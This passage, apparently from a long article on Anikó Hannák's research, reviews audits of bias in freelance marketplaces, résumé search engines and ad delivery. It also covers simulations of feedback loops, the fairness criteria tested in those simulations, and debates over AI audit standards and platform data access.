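Reviews could carry such a bias into the ranking. Suppose two equally good cleaners complete 100 jobs each, and customers review 50 of the man's jobs and 45 of the woman's. If the site ranks workers by number of reviews, she will appear below him. She will then get fewer jobs and fall further behind, even though the ranking formula doesn't use gender.

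To see whether rankings differed, the team searched for every type of task in TaskRabbit's ten largest cities. Overall, Black workers ranked slightly lower than comparable White workers, and Asian workers ranked higher. When race and gender were modeled together, White women and Black men ranked below White men, but Black women ranked above them. The coefficient for women also had opposite signs in New York and San Francisco. The summary by Northeastern University's Algorithm Auditing Research Group therefore oversimplifies these findings by stating that female and minority workers appear lower in search results.

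Hannák and colleagues think TaskRabbit probably didn't intend any of this, and suggest that its algorithm absorbed the bias from customers' behaviour. Their data support this only partly. The ranking regression controlled for ratings and the number of reviews. If bias had reached the ranking only through those two, the controls should have removed most of the link with race and gender, but it remained. The number of reviews was not significantly related to rank. Biased feedback also doesn't explain why Black women, whose ratings were if anything lower, ranked above White men. If customers' bias did shape the ranking, it was probably through something the team couldn't observe, such as which profiles customers clicked on.

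These ranking findings may also be less certain than they look, because the same worker often appeared in several lists of results and the regression doesn't seem to account for that.

On Fiverr, the team found no link between workers' rank and their race, gender, or anything else it had measured, including ratings, although the site said it ranked workers by ratings. Biased feedback therefore did not visibly bias the ranking, but customers could still read the reviews.

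The paper suggests several remedies. A site could show only a worker's latest reviews and hide the total, so that having few reviews matters less. It could also raise the ratings of groups that customers systematically mark down, though the authors expect this would be controversial. TaskRabbit already had a third option, "Quick Assign", which gave a job to any available worker so that customers couldn't choose by photo.

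### Résumé search engines

Recruiters also use search tools that rank the résumés on job sites. Le Chen led a 2018 study of these tools, *Investigating the Impact of Gender on Rank in Resume Search Engines*, which Hannak co-authored. The team searched Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder for 35 job titles in 20 American cities and collected data on about 855,000 candidates, according to the abstract reproduced by beSpacific, a legal research blog. The team estimated how likely each candidate was to be a man, probably from first names.

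The regressions predicted the base-2 logarithm of a candidate's rank. They controlled for education, experience, how well the candidate's current job title matched the search, and how recently the candidate had updated the résumé, along with skills and other details where a site showed them. The model also allowed for differences between cities and job titles.

Among the top 100 candidates, men had rank numbers about 3% lower (better) than comparable women on Indeed, 2% lower on Monster and 5% lower on CareerBuilder (coefficients of −0.042, −0.028 and −0.071). Around rank 50, this put men one to two and a half places higher. Other features mattered far more. On Indeed, the most recently updated résumé in a list had a rank number about a quarter that of the least recently updated, other things being equal.

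The gender gap was small but consistent. The team also compared only men and women in the same narrow bins for job title, city, education, experience and other attributes. In these matched groups, men in the top 100 had an advantage of roughly 3.5% on all three sites. Men had an advantage in all 12 models, which covered each site's top 100 and top 1,000 with and without matching, and the difference was significant in 11. However, according to the abstract, the search engines did not use inferred gender as an explicit ranking feature. The gap may have come from a difference between men and women that the team did not measure.

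MIT Technology Review (2021) later asked job sites how they dealt with bias. LinkedIn had added a second algorithm to make its recommended matches representative by gender. Monster had no such correction and relied on attracting diverse users and on employers reporting unrepresentative results. CareerBuilder said it focused on teaching employers to remove bias from their job advertisements.

### The limits of observational evidence

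Synthetic accounts can isolate the effect of one feature, but researchers can't change a real freelancer's race. The two job studies therefore had to compare existing workers, who may have differed in ways the controls missed, such as how quickly they answered messages or how good their work was. Location is another problem, because a customer who hires only within a mostly White town will appear to prefer White workers.

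Controls can also hide bias. Women on TaskRabbit had an average of 33 reviews and men 59, a far larger gap than the 10% that remained for White women after the controls. Much of the gap disappears because the regression compares workers who have completed the same number of tasks. That is the right comparison if women chose to take on fewer jobs. But if customers were less willing to hire them, the control removes the discrimination the study was looking for. These two explanations can't be told apart from the data, which include reviews and ratings but not customers' hiring decisions.

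The TaskRabbit and Fiverr profiles came only from workers who still had accounts. If Black workers or women had left more often after poor treatment, the study would have missed those with the worst experiences. In the résumé study, mistakes in guessing gender would usually make a real gap look smaller.

Hannák and colleagues propose an experiment that could settle some of these questions. Researchers would build a mock marketplace from real profiles and ask volunteers whom they would hire, varying a worker's photo or reviews while holding everything else constant. Hannák and colleagues also cite a field experiment on Airbnb, which found that hosts were less likely to rent to members of racial minorities. That finding makes customer bias on TaskRabbit and Fiverr more plausible, but it can't show how much of the gap in reviews is due to such bias.

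## Fairness models, gaps in auditing and proposed standards

An audit can show that a platform treats groups differently, but outsiders can't swap in another algorithm to see whether it would do better. Hannak's group in Zurich therefore also began building simulations. Ionescu, Hannák and Joseph argue in *An Agent-based Model to Evaluate Interventions on Online Dating Platforms* (2021) that experiments on real platforms are slow, expensive and often limited to what companies will allow, whereas a simulation can test a harmful idea without hurting anyone. Some changes to their simulated dating site made long-term relationships between people of the same race up to 10% less common, but the effect depended on assumptions about social norms and often conflicted with the site's profits.

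Stefania Ionescu, who led that study, also led a 2023 paper on how human and algorithmic biases affect groups of content creators when a platform recommends what is already popular. A follow-up led by Salima Jaoua, *The Order of Recommendation Matters* (2025), proposes a way to give creators of similar quality similar attention while keeping users satisfied.

### Feedback loops

A feedback loop forms when a system's decisions change the system itself or the data it later receives. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, reviewed 24 papers on these loops and sorted the loops into five types by what the decision changes.

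| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the system | People whose accents a voice assistant misunderstands stop using it | Representation |
| Individual | The person | Recommended news shifts a reader's political opinion | Historical |
| Feature | The data describing the person | Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score | Measurement |
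| Outcome | The result the system predicts | A high interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default | Measurement |
| ML model | The data that train the model | A lender learns only about people who got loans | Representation |

Representation bias means the data don't match the population. Historical bias means the data are accurate but reflect the effects of past unfair treatment. Measurement bias means the recorded data represent the truth less accurately for some groups than for others.

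The last loop in the table works as follows:

1. A model uses an applicant's features, such as a credit score, to estimate the chance of repayment.
2. The lender grants the loan if the estimate is above a threshold.
3. If the lender grants the loan, it later learns whether the borrower repaid, and adds the borrower's features and the result to its training data. If it refuses, it learns nothing and adds nothing.
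4. The lender retrains the model on the enlarged data and applies it to the next applicants.

If a lender's first model underestimates how often one group repays, few members of that group get loans, so the lender collects few of the records that would correct the mistake. This feedback loop would not arise if the lender could learn the outcome for every applicant, including those it rejected.

Pagan and colleagues simulated this with a site that recommends a video to 1,000 users. On a scale from 0 to 1, average interest in the video was 0.7 in one group and 0.3 in the other. The site started with an untrained model and learned only from the users it recommended the video to. Its predictions soon became accurate for the more interested group but stayed poor for the other group much longer. The predictions for that group eventually improved because a few of its members scored high enough to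 get the recommendation. A lender that refused everyone in a group would never get the data to correct its predictions about them.

The other simulations used the same site. In the sampling loop, users left if they got no recommendation, and their replacements tended to come from whichever group was larger. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89. Feedback loops can also reduce bias. In the feature loop, the site began by underestimating one group's interest by 0.2, and users' clicks gradually removed the error.

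These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The feature loop removed the bias because each new click was accurate evidence of interest. Reviews on a freelance site could work differently, since the number a worker receives partly reflects the old ranking. The simulations show what each loop can do, but not how common it is on real platforms. An audit would have to follow the same people over time to measure that, but Hannak's freelance study analysed each worker's profile at a single point in time.

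### Fairness in online advertising

A job advertisement may reach mostly men even when the advertiser wants to reach everyone. One reason is that platforms favour users who seem likely to click. In an earlier experiment by researchers including Sapiezynski and Mislove, Meta showed lumber jobs mostly to white men and supermarket cashier jobs disproportionately to women. Another reason is what economists call a competitive spillover. If other advertisers bid more to reach women, a job advertiser who bids the same for everyone will lose more of the auctions for women.

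Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery*, simulated what would happen if platforms had to correct such gaps. In their model, the platform shows the job ad when

*p × a > b*

where *p* is the user's chance of clicking, *a* is what the advertiser pays per click, and *b* is what the platform would earn by showing something else. If *a* is 0.20 and *b* is 0.03, the platform shows the ad to anyone with more than a 15% chance of clicking. If competition raises *b* to 0.06 for women, a woman needs a 30% chance. Equally interested women are then less likely to see the job.

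The study compared several criteria of group fairness, which requires some statistic of a system's decisions to be equal across groups. Three matter most here:

- Statistical parity: the same share of each group sees the ad.
- Equality of opportunity: among people who would click, the same share of each group sees the ad.
- Predictive parity: among people who see the ad, the same share of each group clicks.

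Fairness criteria can conflict. Suppose 50 of 1,000 men and 10 of 1,000 women would click on an ad if they saw it. The platform shows the ad to 100 men, 30 of whom click, and to 20 women, 6 of whom click. The click rate is 30% in both groups, which satisfies predictive parity. The ad has also reached 60% of the interested people in both groups, which satisfies equality of opportunity. But 10% of men and only 2% of women have seen it, which fails statistical parity.

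#### What fairness costs the platform

The team ran each simulation 30 times, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women. When the groups differed only in how likely they were to click, statistical parity was by far the most expensive of the three criteria. In the most extreme case, with average click chances of 4.8% for men and 0.5% for women, it cost the platform about 4% of its earnings, while predictive parity cost about 0.01%. When the groups differed only because of competition, all three cost the same, since meeting one meant meeting the others.

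Predictive parity required little sacrifice, but it also did little to change who saw the ad. The men and women who saw it already clicked at similar rates without any fairness rule, so the gap between men and women in seeing the ad stayed nearly the same. The US Department of Justice sued Meta over this kind of gap, and in the settlement Meta agreed to aim for statistical parity between the people an ad could reach and the people who see it. If women click less on ads for some jobs because they have rarely seen such jobs offered to them, requiring equal click rates would preserve the problem.

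Baumann, Hannak and Christoph Heitz showed in 2022 that predictive parity can also perversely require a system to choose the *least* promising people in a group. This happens when the click rate that both groups must share is below one group's average, so the platform has to leave out the members most likely to click to bring that group's rate down.

Baumann and colleagues mention the 4% loss alongside the industry's annual revenue of nearly $100 billion, but the 4% applies only to ad slots for which such an ad competes, so the total loss would be much smaller. They also call the delivery of such ads "inherently unfair", which is too strong, because ordinary delivery met every criterion when they gave men and women the same chance of clicking and the platform the same alternatives for both groups.

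#### Equality that helps nobody

The simulations also produced "leveling down", in which a fairness rule harms one group without helping the other. In the example above, the platform could reach statistical parity by showing the ad to 20 men instead of 100, without showing it to any more women. This was the platform's most profitable way to comply when competition for women's attention was strong. If competition was very strong, showing the ad to nobody was the most profitable option.

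The proposed remedy is to require the platform to show the ad as many times in total as it did before the fairness rule. In the example, the platform would have to show it to 120 people, 60 from each group. More women and fewer men would see the ad, and the platform would give up the money it would have earned from other ads. In the simulations this prevented leveling down, but at a higher cost to the platform, which might still pass that cost on to advertisers unless regulators stopped it.

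The model leaves out much of the real auction, assumes that platforms predict clicks accurately and uses invented populations, so its exact percentages are weak evidence about Meta or Google. Leveling down is a more general risk, because it can happen whenever a platform is free to meet a target by showing fewer ads. Baumann and colleagues recommend mandatory independent audits that check how a platform achieves fairness and who is worse off as a result.

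### What auditors have studied

In *WEIRD Audits?* (2024), Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak examined which platforms and people audits have covered. The title refers to the criticism that psychology relied too much on people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. The same concern applies to audits because an algorithm selects from different content in each language and country, so a result from the United States may not hold elsewhere.

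The researchers searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for papers published through 2024. They found 3,590 and kept 280 after reading titles and abstracts. They then read the full texts and kept 176 audits. Of the 104 papers they removed at this stage, 50 were about systems that the public can't use directly, such as police facial recognition.

| Platform | Audits | Country | Audits | Language | Audits |
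|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 67 | United States | 100 | English | 132 |
| YouTube | 31 | Germany | 24 | German | 15 |
| Bing | 16 | United Kingdom | 10 | Russian | 9 |
| Twitter | 14 | France | 8 | French | 7 |
| Facebook | 13 | Russia | 7 | Chinese, Italian, Spanish | 5 each |

One audit can count towards several platforms, countries or languages. The reviewers classed 44 audits as covering a mix of countries rather than assigning them to individual ones. No audit focused on Hindi, which has about 600 million speakers, and at most two covered Instagram. Researchers at Swiss institutions co-wrote 15 of the audits, but none focused on Switzerland.

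The reviewers searched in English, which could have exaggerated the dominance of English. They checked for audits in Mandarin and in five European languages other than English and found none, so the effect is probably small. They may have missed more studies of generative AI, whose authors often don't call their tests audits.

Urman and colleagues also criticize the field for reducing gender and race to two categories. Of the 38 audits that considered gender, 32 used only male and female. But only 5 of the 17 that considered race used two categories, such as white and Black, although several others used just three.

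#### How far the criticism applies to Hannak

Hannak's audits share many of these limits. Her studies of search engines, prices and résumés relied on American participants, cities or server locations, as did the 2025 audit of AI Overviews. Three of her search audits centred on Google. She otherwise covered a wider range of platforms than the field has, including shops, travel agencies and job sites. The review includes only ten audits of online commerce.

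The freelance and résumé studies treated gender as binary. The 2013 search audit is a partial exception because it set the gender of one synthetic account to "other". The résumé study and 11 other audits in the review considered gender alone, without race or age. The freelance study used three racial categories, White, Black and Asian, with no separate category for Latino workers or people of mixed background.

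The freelance study's use of photos to label workers' gender is defensible, because customers also judged workers by their photos. But it doesn't help a non-binary worker who wants to know how the site treats people like them. The same argument doesn't apply to the résumé study, in which the researchers estimated gender without knowing what recruiters perceived.

#### A resource for wider audits

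GoogleTrendArchive, the group's public record of surges in Google searches, could help auditors look beyond the United States. Google keeps its list of surging searches available for only seven days. Urman and colleagues saved the list daily from 28 November 2024 to 3 January 2026, with the queries in their original languages. The archive lets researchers discover what people were searching for, whereas the standard Google Trends tool requires them to choose a search term first. Hannak's 2013 audit took many of its queries from Google's list of popular searches, and an auditor could now do something similar in 125 countries.

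The archive has gaps totalling about 14 days, and the researchers had to estimate the end times of 14.8% of the surges. Google also decides what counts as a surge and groups related queries by a method it hasn't published, so differences between countries may partly reflect Google's settings.

### Public views and the panel on AI audits

Hannak's public statements mostly concern the everyday effects of platforms. In her 2020 interview with the University of Zurich, she said she wanted students to be critical of technology, "both what they use and also what they will develop". She added that they should always think of a system's users and the society in which they will use it.

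She also takes part in the debate about standards as vice chair of the AI audit panel at the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific organization based in Switzerland. The panel, led by Wendy Hui Kyong Chun of Simon Fraser University, had 16 members, according to IPIE's *Towards A Global AI Auditing Framework* (2025).

The panel announced its framework in IPIE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It makes four main demands:

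- Auditors must be independent and highly qualified.
- They must have full access to models, data and documentation.
- Audits must consider effects worldwide, along the whole supply chain from the mining of rare earths to the development of models.
- The findings and recommendations must be public.

These are the panel's collective positions. The announcement doesn't quote Hannak, but it quotes Chun, who compares AI companies to oil and tobacco firms, and another member, Alondra Nelson, who warns of "profound risks" to societies and the environment. Hannak's 2020 call for laws that make companies disclose their algorithms is close to the panel's demand for access, though she would not necessarily use Chun's comparisons.

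#### Cost, confidentiality and missing standards

The most obvious objection is cost. Hannak's first two outside audits each cost no more than $400 in participant payments, plus the researchers' time. An audit that follows a system from the mining of raw materials to the finished model would be a far larger project, and the panel's announcement doesn't say who would pay. If companies hire their own auditors, the auditors have a reason to please them. Large platforms, which the EU's Digital Services Act already requires to have third-party audits, can probably afford independent ones, but a small developer might not be able to. It would be sensible to require the full process only where a system could affect many people or do serious harm.

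Companies can also object that full access would expose trade secrets and users' personal data. That is a weak reason to refuse access rather than control it, since auditors could examine the material under confidentiality rules and the framework calls for publishing their findings, not the models. Some findings might still reveal how a system works, and the company alone shouldn't decide what to withhold. In its earlier literature review, IPIE (2024) warned that internal auditors usually get better access than outsiders but that their results may never leave the company.

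The lack of agreed standards is a harder problem, which the panel acknowledges. Beyond principles such as "highly qualified" and "full access", an auditor needs to know how much noise to expect or how large a difference counts as discrimination. The ad-delivery study shows that an ad can satisfy two definitions of fairness and fail a third, so a single test is not enough. A standard could require auditors to report several measures and justify their choice. The panel's literature review similarly recommends shared protocols that each country can adapt, rather than identical audits everywhere.

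### The campaign for platform data

Hannak's group has also joined a campaign to get more data from platforms. Mozilla Foundation's *Tell YouTube, TikTok, Meta, LinkedIn and X* lists the Social Computing Group at the University of Zurich among the organizations that launched it, though it doesn't mention Hannak. On 3 October 2025, the campaigners first asked the platforms for the 1,000 most-viewed public posts in each EU country. LinkedIn, YouTube, Meta and X declined, as did TikTok after considering the request.

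A short list could be quite informative because a few posts get most of the attention. In one sample of YouTube videos that Mozilla cites, 4% received 94% of the views. Researchers could use such lists to see which posts platforms spread most widely and to notice a health scam or an election hoax sooner. The lists wouldn't show whether a post had spread because of the algorithm, the author's existing followers or coverage elsewhere.

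The request relies on Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act. EFCSN (2025), a European network of fact-checkers, explains that the article requires very large platforms to give researchers prompt access to publicly accessible data on their sites to study systemic risks. The campaigners have a plausible case, since the posts are public. A platform could answer that the ranking is not public, because users can see individual posts but not a list of the most viewed. Before the request went out, AlgorithmWatch's *Reality check and a special present* (2025) said the group was prepared to challenge a refusal.

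The complaint is credible because existing access is poor. The European Commission has preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta hindered researchers, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. *Auditing Meta and TikTok Research API Data Access under Article 40(12)* (2026) tested the interfaces through which the two companies supply data to researchers. Restrictions removed up to about 83% of the contextual information attached to posts and in some cases limited researchers to about 1,000 requests a day. An auditor who relied only on these interfaces would have a sample that the audited company had filtered.
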